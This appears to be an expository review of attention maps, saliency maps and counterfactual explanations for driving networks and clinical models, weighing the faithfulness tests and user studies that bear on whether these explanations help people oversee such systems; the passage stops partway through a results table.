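# Attention maps and counterfactual explanations in self-driving cars and clinical decision support, and whether they help people oversee the systems

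## What the two kinds of explanation are and who uses them

Attention maps and counterfactual explanations are two ways to explain a machine-learning model's output. An attention map shows the weights that a model's attention layer applies to parts of its input. It looks like a heatmap when laid over a camera image or an X-ray. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different output. Researchers have applied both to the neural networks that drive automated cars and to clinical decision support, the software that gives clinicians a risk estimate, diagnosis or treatment suggestion for a patient. Both fields rely on people to oversee the systems, and explanations are one of the aids those people may receive.

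A learned model is a function that takes in pieces of information called input features (such as an image region, a blood glucose value or a joint angle) and returns an output such as a steering angle or a probability of disease. It is written $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples in the training data. Nobody writes down a rule, and nothing in training makes any one weight correspond to a reason that a person would recognise, so an engineer can inspect every weight and still not know why a car braked. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, observed that a network's architecture and internal activity may have no obvious relation to the function it computes. Larger networks are even harder to understand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell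 (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a toy network with two layers of 20 neurons that had 941 weights, while the large image networks of the time had more than ten million.

### Attention maps and saliency maps

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built an early attention layer for translating English into French. Their network first turns each English word into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries some information about the surrounding words. Before the network produces a French word, a small sub-network gives each English position $j$ a score $e_j$ for how well it matches the word about to come. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

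$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on. Because the weights are part of this computation, displaying them requires no extra calculation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as grids of grey squares. For "European Economic Area", the bright squares ran backwards from "Area" to "European", matching the French word order.

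In an image network, the positions are regions of the picture. Kim and Canny divided each road image into a 10-by-20 grid, which gives 200 weights. The weights sum to one whatever the image contains, so they rank the regions against each other but don't measure whether any region mattered much.

A saliency map is a heatmap computed after the fact that scores how much each image region influenced an output. It needs no attention layer and no retraining. For the widely used method Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, the user first picks an output to explain, say "dog". Running the network backwards yields gradients, which measure how much the dog score would change if each value in a late layer rose slightly. That layer consists of a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Averaging the gradients over a grid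 gives it a single weight $\alpha_k^c$ for the chosen class $c$, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM gives one heatmap for "cat" and another for "dog". Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that attention weights, by contrast, do not belong to any particular output class, so a tumour classifier's ordinary attention map is the same for "malignant" as for "benign".

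Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that attention weights describe one point in the computation, while most saliency methods cover the whole path from input to output. By the point that attention weights describe, the vector for one region may already contain information from other regions. They conclude that developers who want to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods. Researchers still dispute how far attention weights can serve as explanations.

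Saliency maps are now being applied to current driving systems. *TuringPAI* (2026) reports them for a vision-language-action model, which takes images from cameras, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory, the sequence of future positions planned for the vehicle. The maps cover seven camera views and were made with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight line from a blank or neutral input to the real one. In one scene, the maps for one version of the model highlighted the area around a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, at the front left, while the maps for another version barely did. The paper describes this as a qualitative difference that "may indicate" an extra visual cue, and a heatmap alone can't support a much stronger claim.

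### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, without describing the inside of the network. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes this as answering "why not?", where other explanations answer "why?".

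To find such an input, Wachter and colleagues turn training around. Training holds the data fixed and searches for good weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the search runs over inputs:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x_i,x')$$

The original input is $x_i$, the candidate counterfactual is $x'$, and $y'$ is the output the person wants. The squared term penalises candidates whose output differs from $y'$. The term $d(x_i,x')$ is the distance between the candidate and the original, so it penalises large changes. The weight of the squared term relative to the distance is $\lambda$. In practice the algorithm finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. Different random starting points can lead to different counterfactuals, which a developer can offer as alternatives.

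Most of the trouble is in the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature $k$ typically varies in the data. Dividing by it puts features with different units on a common scale. Summing absolute differences, as opposed to squares, favours answers that change a few features and leave the rest exactly as they were. They tried this on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual for one student had a grade-point average of −1.6, which no student can have. With the scaled distance the student's grades stayed put and only the exam score moved. (The paper also works through a diabetes risk score.)

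Beyond meeting the formula's basic aim, then, a counterfactual must change few things and use plausible values. Plausibility matters for images because an algorithm can often flip an image classifier's output by altering pixels so slightly that a person can barely see the difference. The altered picture satisfies the formula very well but doesn't help anyone understand the output. Wachter and colleagues suggested that such pictures lie just outside the space of real images, and held that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could characterise that space. The change must also be one that a person could actually make, since nobody can act on advice to be younger.

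These requirements conflict. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, notes that many of the usual measures conflict, that even very similar methods produce markedly different counterfactuals, and that no method is best overall. Some conflicts are logically unavoidable. Amgoud and Cooper proved that no method can always return an answer, build it entirely from new feature values, and also guarantee that every input containing those values gets a different decision. Wachter and colleagues' definition lacks this last guarantee because it holds all other features constant, so an applicant who reaches £45,000 by moving to a less secure job might still be refused.

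### Faithfulness, plausibility and the intervention test

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a model reports an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, and the heatmap highlights the heart. A radiologist will find that plausible. If somebody then covers the heart and the model gives the same answer with the same confidence, the heatmap was unfaithful, and inspecting it more closely would not have revealed this. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

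Covering the heart is an intervention test, which changes or removes something the explanation names and measures whether the output changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran a systematic version on models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. They divided each image into 256 patches, greyed out one patch at a time, recorded how far the answer shifted, and compared the result with the model's attention map. For the basic version of the medical model MedGemma, the rank correlation between the two was −0.098, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If anything, the patches that received more attention affected the answer slightly less. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no influence for its attention to match. Sadanandan and Behzadan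 also tested two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays, and the saliency maps for these matched the areas radiologists had outlined much better than chance, which makes the poor results hard to attribute to X-rays themselves.

Intervention tests can also mislead. An X-ray with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change simply because the image is odd. Poolpol and colleagues measured this effect in a breast MRI classifier. They removed patches in the order a heatmap ranked them, most important first, and tracked how fast the model's confidence fell, with a lower score meaning a more faithful map. When they painted patches black, one of the best methods scored almost the same as a random ordering (0.346 against 0.355). When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's attention computation, which added no artificial black to the image,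 the same method scored 0.336 and the random ordering 0.512. Their classifier was only moderately accurate (57%), so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better ones, but the way patches were removed clearly affected the scores. *HiLRP* (2026) compares more widely, testing 14 methods on 10 network designs. No earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer, the attention-based kind of image network, and one standard faithfulness score was indistinguishable from noise.

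Finding a counterfactual means running the model on a changed input and getting a different output, so the change is known to affect the prediction. If a counterfactual changes a student's race, the prediction depends on race. But as Wachter and colleagues warn, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, since each one shows only some of the features on which the output depends.

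### Who oversees, and when

Developers oversee a model before release. They have time, access to its weights and thousands of test cases, and they can retrain it. During use, the overseer is a clinician or a safety driver, who sits in an automated test vehicle ready to take the controls. Clinicians and safety drivers handle one case at a time and can only override the system, and the driver has just seconds to do so. After someone has been hurt, investigators work from whatever records the system kept. The output directly affects patients and passengers, who usually have the least information.

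*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on explanation in driving and finds that explanations can help developers debug the system, help users judge how far to trust it, and help trace fault and liability after accidents. The review also describes how the human role shrinks as automation grows. At level 3, the driver may do other things but must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, no one needs to be ready, and passengers may have very little insight into decisions that put them at physical risk and no way to contest them. Wachter and colleagues list three aims that an explanation might serve for people affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what to change for a better result next time.

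An explanation can meet only part of what an overseer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions for effective oversight: causal power (the means to change what happens), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) specifies that this knowledge covers the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences. Explanations can add to an overseer's knowledge but don't provide causal power, so a passenger with a perfectly faithful attention map but no brake pedal still cannot oversee the car.

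### Three abilities and how to measure them

Informed oversight is a person's ability to predict what a system will do, notice when it is wrong, and correct or contest the result. Researchers test each of these abilities with a different kind of experiment.

In a test called forward simulation, researchers show people an input with an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. The important comparison is with people who saw only the input.

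Experiments measure whether people notice errors by mixing correct and incorrect outputs and recording which ones participants accept. Accepting an incorrect output is called over-reliance. The correct outputs are needed because a participant who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Correction is judged by its outcome, such as whether the clinician's final diagnosis is right, the safety driver brakes in time, or a patient can identify a wrong entry in the record and get the decision reviewed. For developers, the test is whether the repaired model improves. Stefanowski describes networks that classified photographs of faces and tended to label people wearing neckties as not smiling. Saliency maps helped to expose the necktie as a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. The researchers then applied methods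 for removing an unwanted concept from a trained network, and most of these improved the measures of fairness between groups.

An explanation can help people do well on such tasks without being faithful, so usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the heatmaps had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

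Ratings of trust or satisfaction measure none of the three abilities. They record how people feel about an explanation, which may depend only on how plausible it looks. In a survey that Stefanowski reports, 148 people chose the best of several heatmaps for pictures of animals, and their choices tended to match the body parts they had already named as important, such as an elephant's trunk. A developer can learn from this what people expect to see. Confidence is no better a measure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people a redesigned display for checking the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*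 (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) also warns about artificial tasks. Forward simulation is arguably one of these, since doctors don't have to guess the software's output as part of their job.

A question about trust can still be informative if it has a right answer. Selvaraju and colleagues showed untrained people heatmaps from a stronger and a weaker network that had made identical predictions, and the heatmaps helped them identify the stronger one.

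## A steering network that shows where it looks

The steering networks common in 2017 were trained on recordings of people driving and learned to imitate the driver's steering from the camera image. They could follow a road reasonably well, but nobody could say which parts of the image they responded to. Kim and Canny, at the University of California, Berkeley, added an attention layer to such a network and then checked whether the regions with high weights affected the steering. Their check is more relevant today than the network itself, which is tiny by current standards and only steers.

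### From camera image to steering angle

The network receives an image 80 pixels high and 160 wide. Five convolution layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the image, turn it into the 10-by-20 grid, with 64 numbers in each cell. The attention layer scores every cell using those numbers and a memory of earlier frames, then weights the cells as Bahdanau and colleagues' translation network does. Kim and Canny kept all 200 weighted vectors side by side instead of adding them up, which made the predictions noticeably more accurate. From these 12,800 numbers and the memory, the network predicts how sharply the car should turn, and a standard formula converts the turn into a steering angle.

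This design limits what the map can show. Because the later layers handle each cell separately, they can multiply the values from a lightly weighted cell by large numbers, so a faint patch on the map may still affect the steering. The steering also depends on the network's memory, whose contents don't appear on a map of the current frame.

The data consisted of about 16 hours of driving, or over 1.2 million frames, from the company Comma.ai, the online school Udacity and a Hyundai research centre. Most of it was highway driving in clear weather during the day. Kim and Canny left out frames in which the car had almost stopped.

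Attention did not make the steering worse. On unseen Comma.ai frames the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, against 2.54 and 2.58 for two networks without attention. On the Udacity data all the networks were between 4.12 and 4.19 degrees. (Errors on the training frames were below 0.6 degrees everywhere, so every version fitted its own recordings far better than new ones.)

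### Masking one region at a time

In the second stage, the algorithm enlarges the finished attention map to the size of the image and scatters 500 points over it at random, with more points where the weights are high. A clustering method called DBSCAN groups points that lie close together, within a frame and across neighbouring frames, and discards isolated points. The algorithm then outlines each group, sets every pixel inside to zero, and runs the network again. It keeps the region on the map only if the prediction gets worse.

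In an invented example, the human driver steers 5 degrees to the left and the network predicts 6, an error of 1 degree. The attention map has three bright regions.

| Region | Attention weight | Prediction when masked | Error when masked | Change in output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane marking | 0.5 | 9° | 4° | 3° | Kept |
| Bush | 0.3 | 6° | 1° | 0° | Removed |
| Shadow on the road | 0.2 | 5° | 0° | 1° | Removed |

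The test handles the lane marking and the bush correctly, but it wrongly removes the shadow because the prediction improves without it. The shadow was pulling the steering off by a degree, which a developer would badly want to know. The test misses this because Kim and Canny measured lost accuracy rather than the change in output. Measuring accuracy also requires a recording of what a human driver did, which a car driving itself doesn't have. Measuring the change in output would avoid both problems.

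On the Comma.ai data, 62% of the attended regions failed the test, and on the Hyundai data 58% did. Kim and Canny call these regions spurious, meaning only that masking them did no harm. Spurious features in the earlier sense, such as the necktie in the smile classifier, do affect the output and would normally pass this test. Kim and Canny explain the high figures by saying that attention first picks out anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers determine what it is. This is plausible, but it means that anyone who reads the unfiltered heatmap as a list of reasons would be wrong about more than half of it.

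The percentages are less reliable than they look. A black polygon in the road is as unnatural as the grey square on the X-ray, and the network may steer differently because of the polygon, in which case the test keeps a region that had no influence. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *What Do They See?* by filling the gap with realistic background. The test can also remove regions that did have influence. If the left and right lane markings carry the same information, masking either one alone may change nothing, and the test would remove both. The steering-network paper is also inconsistent about what masking means. Its introduction describes setting attention weights to zero, while its method section describes setting pixels to zero. Zeroing pixels changes the image that the whole network receives, whereas zeroing weights leaves the image unchanged and blocks the region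 at one point in the computation.

Kim and Canny wanted explanations that passengers, insurers, police and developers could use. They tested the maps on recorded video, without involving any of those people, so the experiment provides evidence about the network but very little about whether the maps help people oversee it.

### Can attention weights explain a prediction?

Two years later, researchers who work on text began arguing over this. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both expectations on networks that classify texts, answer questions and compare sentences.

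Attention and gradients agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on one set of newsgroup posts. Correlations between attention and the effect of deleting words one at a time were similarly low. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder, which mixes information between words, with a simple one that handles each word separately, the film-review correlation rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the mixing causes much of the disagreement.

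In the second test, they shuffled a trained network's attention weights, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one hostile film review, the original weights were highest on the word "waste". The new weights were highest on "was" instead, yet the network classified the review as negative with the same confidence. In some cases the prediction did change, such as when a few words in a hospital discharge summary gave away diabetes and the attention was moved elsewhere.

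Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but criticized their search for alternative attention weights. Finding a second explanation does not make the first one false. The search also bypassed the parts of the network that compute attention weights, which are trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights for each text separately, which left so much freedom that their success was hardly surprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, though their weights differed less dramatically from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

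They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights on every word, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. So the original weights did contain real information about which words are informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concluded that people should hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. I think the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Both find that a network can often reach the same output with different weights, but they differ over how much that matters.

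Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed the attention weights to be equal and retrained their networks. Two news classifiers did about as well as before (the score on one fell only from 0.964 to 0.960), so they dropped both from the study, since attention can hardly explain a network that performs as well without it. By that standard, Kim and Canny's finding that attention left the steering error unchanged is less reassuring. Removing attention barely raised the error on the Comma.ai and Udacity data. The same network did clearly worse without attention only on the Hyundai data, with an error of 1.57 degrees against 1.18 to 1.25, and a different design without attention reached 1.27 there.

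In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. A map that explains what the network learned should change substantially as the learned weights are replaced. They then trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that has no training.

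Integrated Gradients, the method behind the recent seven-camera driving maps, gave a mixed result. After several blocks of the network were randomised, a person could still make out the bird in the picture, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had disappeared. Road scenes are full of strong edges, such as lane markings and kerbs, so a map can look sensible for reasons unrelated to driving. The tests are not conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version.

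### When the network learns the wrong cause

Even a perfectly faithful map only describes the network, which may have learned the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network trains on images that include the dashboard, and another trains on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings well, but on the road only the network trained without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light only comes on after braking. This is called causal confusion, where a network treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause.

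More information therefore makes the driving worse, and ordinary testing doesn't reveal it. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic video game that compared two networks, one of which also received the car's past positions. That network predicted recorded driving better (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but when the two networks drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions and the other averaged 3.38. Past positions show what the driver was just doing, and repeating that usually predicts a recording well.

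Kim and Canny's masking test would correctly keep the brake light on the map, because covering the light would ruin the predictions. A developer who saw the light on the heatmap could cover the dashboard and retrain. Such maps help most in cases like this, where the mistake has a location in the image and the person looking at it knows enough to recognize it. De Haan and colleagues' own remedy doesn't depend on anyone noticing the mistake. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then find which inputs it should use by letting it drive or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

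Other forms of the problem have no location in the camera image, so a heatmap cannot show them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the inertia problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. The paper notes that some researchers reject the causal account and blame the shift from recorded situations to those the network's own driving creates, but it describes the whole family of failures as unsolved under either explanation. Fixes for one case have not been shown to work on another. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) finds that learned correlations without a sound causal basis often affect the predictions of current end-to-end models, which go straight from sensor data to a driving plan.

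### Narrower maps and supervised maps

One way to keep attention from highlighting too much is to limit how much information it can pass on. Kim and Bansal (2020) tried this at Waymo, the self-driving company, in *Attentional Bottleneck*. Their planner receives a drawn overhead view of the road, traffic lights and nearby objects instead of a camera image. Ordinary attention produced vague maps that covered nearly everything of possible interest, and it made the planned path less accurate. Their alternative compresses the attended features into a single short list of numbers, so the network has to leave out most of the scene. The planner receives lane layout and similar background separately because the compression would lose them.

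The maps became much sparser, often highlighting a stop sign, a crossing or the car in front, and the planner was slightly more accurate than the one without attention. But the network processes the background through a path with no attention layer, so the heatmap can't show how much the plan depends on it.

Kim and Bansal also edited some scenes. When they deleted the vehicles ahead, the attention moved to a stop sign, and when they turned a red light green, it moved from the light to the vehicles ahead. These edits show that the map responds sensibly to the scene, but showing that the highlighted object determined the path would require measuring the path as well.

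At some junctions, however, the heatmap left out the oncoming lanes, where any driver would look before turning. Kim and Bansal suggest that either the planner did not use those lanes or it used them and the heatmap failed to show it. A developer would need to retrain the planner in the first case and distrust the heatmap in the second, but the heatmap looks the same in both. Adding a car to the oncoming lane and checking whether the planned path changes would help to distinguish the two cases.

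Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, took a more direct approach and trained the attention to fall on the right things. Their starting point was a three-camera driving network whose maps were unreadable even when it drove perfectly. A simulator supplied masks marking vehicles, pedestrians, signs, traffic lights, lane markings and road edges within a set distance. Training then penalised two kinds of error together:

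$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\mathrm{act}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{act}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{att}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{att}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{att}}\approx\sum_j M_j\log\frac{M_j}{A_j}$$

The first term measures how far the steering and acceleration are from the expert's. In the second, $M_j$ is the share of the mask that lies in image cell $j$, and $A_j$ is the share of attention that the cell receives in the network's last attention layer. A cell adds nothing to the penalty if the two shares match, and about 0.8 if it holds half the mask but gets a tenth of the attention. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts.

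The network drove better, especially when training data were scarce. With 14 hours of data, it completed 79% of its simulated routes, up from 41%. With 55 hours, completed routes rose only from 70% to 73%, but the network committed fewer infractions. It needs the masks only in training, and fairly noisy masks still helped. Cars and pedestrians now stood out clearly in the maps.

The supervised maps may not be more faithful. Porres and colleagues judged them by eye, and the network had been trained to produce maps that look right to people. The penalty applies to the last of four attention layers, after the earlier layers have passed information between cells. A cell containing a pedestrian may therefore also carry information about a tree, and the map will highlight the pedestrian even if the network is using the tree. Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitating networks show how much training can change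 attention without changing the predictions, and Bastings and Filippova mention a method that deliberately produces deceptive weights. A supervised map may also be less useful for debugging, because training pushes it away from the dashboard light even if the network still uses the light.

The network drove better when trained with the penalty on the same data, which suggests that the penalty changed what the network uses as well as how its attention map looks. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which tests explanations of general models that answer questions about images, warns that agreement with human attention doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Yet in its deletion tests, maps of where people look predicted which patches mattered to the model better than the model's raw attention did. A map that looks right to people can therefore also be the more faithful one, but only an intervention test on the particular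 model will show whether it is. More recently, *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) scores a driving model by the share of its attention that lands on traffic-critical objects, which again measures agreement with human expectations.

### Tests on current driving models

In recent intervention tests, attention has done better inside the network than outside it. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports a test of a planner that reads from a grid of visual features. Replacing the most attended 5% of cells with the average feature from the same camera moved the planned positions by 0.717 metres. Replacing the same number of random cells moved them by 0.066 metres, and replacing the least attended 5% moved them by less than a millimetre. The test improves on Kim and Canny's by measuring change in output and by not putting black shapes in the picture. But part of the result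 is nearly automatic, because replacing features whose weight is close to zero can hardly change the output.

In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) raised the attention scores of image regions containing other road users in the driving model Alpamayo-R1, without retraining it. Across 50 lane-change scenes, stronger steering moved the trajectory further. Steering the first 8 layers shifted the path by 2 centimetres, and steering all 36 shifted it by 67.6 centimetres. Attention clearly has some causal influence here, but steering it may be a poor way for an overseer to correct the car. The trajectories tended to shift towards the road user in question, which is rarely what someone drawing a car's attention to a cyclist would want.

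For a person reading a heatmap, tests of objects in the scene are more relevant. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) compares several attention-based estimates of an object's importance with a counterfactual measure of its actual effect on the driving. The estimates missed some objects that mattered and flagged others that had little or no effect. This is compatible with the *VLG-Drive* result, because a heavily weighted cell can matter a great deal to the plan while containing information from elsewhere in the scene. The weight is therefore a poor guide to the importance of the object shown beneath it.

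A heatmap may still be useful even if no one interprets it. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) computes saliency maps for three planners that use six cameras, and finds that statistics of the maps help to predict when a planned trajectory will be poor. Software could monitor those statistics and raise a warning, which would be much easier for a safety driver than reading six heatmaps at speed.

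## Edited street scenes that change a driving model's decision

A heatmap that highlights a traffic light does not show whether the light's colour mattered. A developer could find out by showing the model the same street with the light turned green. Researchers at Valeo, a French car-parts supplier, built two methods that produce such edited images automatically. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) changes how things in a street scene look. Its successor, *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023), can also move, add and remove objects. Both mainly explain classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions about a single camera image, such as whether the car can move forward.

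### Why the smallest edit explains nothing

In a camera image, the smallest change that satisfies Wachter and colleagues' formula is usually a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. The images here are 512 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight, typically about 0.005 in either direction from zero, and adds up the results. Shifting every number by 0.004, roughly one step of brightness on an ordinary screen, can move the total by almost 8 if all the shifts push it the same way. If the total is a log-odds score, that is enough to take the probability of "stop" from 98% to 2%, and nobody would see a difference in the image. Real networks are more complicated but have the same weakness. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

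Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and say the difference lies in what the changes mean. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their results can be. A method that relies on the formula alone can therefore return noise instead of a meaningful edit.

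The Valeo methods avoid adversarial examples by using a generator, a network trained to turn a fairly short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. The search changes the code instead of the pixels, so every candidate is a picture the generator can produce. An adversarial example still reveals a fact about the model that an engineer worried about tampering would want to know, but it doesn't show whether the model responds to traffic lights.

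### Changing appearances

STEEX begins with a network that labels every pixel as one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. This layout, $S$, stays fixed throughout. An encoder then summarises the appearance of each class $c$ as a code $z_c$, and the generator $G$ rebuilds the photograph from the layout and the codes. Starting from the original codes, the algorithm takes 100 small steps. At each step it draws the image, runs the decision model on it, and uses gradients to adjust the codes so as to reduce

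$$\ell\bigl(f_w(G(S,z)),\,y'\bigr)+\lambda\sum_c \lVert z_c-z_{i,c}\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the model's output for the drawn image differs from the wanted output $y'$. The second measures how far the codes have moved from the original codes, $z_{i,c}$. Wachter and colleagues' formula has the same two parts, but here the search is over codes and distance is measured between them. The weight $\lambda$ also multiplies the distance term instead of the first, so raising it favours smaller edits. Jacob and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 for every image, the highest value at which more than 99.5% of decisions still flipped on the training images.

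A user can also restrict the search to chosen classes by freezing all the other codes. In one scene, a car is stopped ahead at a traffic light and the model outputs "stop". The unrestricted search changed the output to "move forward" by turning the light green and switching off the car's brake lights. It wasn't clear whether both edits were necessary, so Jacob and colleagues let only the traffic light change. The green light alone changed the output to "move forward", even though the stopped car still blocked the way. A car that acted on this output could drive into the one in front. A heatmap highlighting both the light and the car would not have revealed this problem.

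When only the buildings could change, green gleams on the facades changed the model's decision to "move forward" and red gleams changed it to "stop". This is a reason to investigate the model, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a restricted search can only change the permitted part of the scene and may change it much more than it would vary on a real street. The gleams show that facades can flip the decision, but not how often they affect it in ordinary driving.

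STEEX flipped more than 99.5% of decisions for each of the five classifiers tested (one for driving and four for faces). A method that added invisible noise could do just as well, so image quality is the more demanding test. It is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On driving scenes, STEEX scored 58.8 and an earlier method scored 141.6, while a third method produced almost uniformly grey pictures. Rebuilding the photographs without any edit scored 56.3, so the generator accounts for nearly all of the loss in realism.

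### Moving, adding and removing objects

STEEX keeps the layout fixed, so it cannot show whether the distance to the car in front matters. OCTET uses a generator that composes each scene from 40 "blobs". Five numbers, $\phi_k$, give a blob's position, size, proportions and angle, and a longer list, $\psi_k$, gives its appearance. The generator is trained without labels for the blobs, but many come to represent particular things, such as a car in the middle of the road. Zemni and colleagues identify them by switching off one blob at a time and checking what disappears from the image. A blob vanishes when its size is zero or less, so the search can add or remove a car by changing that number.

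The objective has the same two parts as before, with a different distance:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{40}\Bigl(\lVert\phi_k-\phi_{i,k}\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi_{i,k}\rVert_1\Bigr)$$

This distance adds up absolute differences, as Wachter and colleagues' does, so the search tends to change only a few blobs. Users can restrict the search to certain blobs, positions, or appearances.

In one scene, the model predicted that the car could go left. Either moving a yellow car further left or painting a double line on the road reversed this prediction. In another scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, yet the model did not output "stop". It would have done so if that car had been closer with brighter brake lights, or if a second vehicle had been braking. Zemni and colleagues had not expected the second vehicle to have this effect.

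OCTET changed the driving model's decision in about 80% to 100% of cases, depending on how heavily its objective penalised distance from the original scene. Its images were more realistic than those of STEEX. Each image takes about 28 seconds to generate, which is fast enough for a developer but far too slow for a safety driver.

### Finding a planted fault

Zemni and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people. They trained a classifier to predict whether the car can turn right and deliberately gave it a flaw, so that cars on the left also influenced the answer. They randomly split 40 volunteers who were familiar with deep learning into two groups. Everyone studied 16 images with the model's decisions, and one group also saw a counterfactual for each. Both groups then predicted the model's output for 12 new images without explanations.

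| | With counterfactuals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
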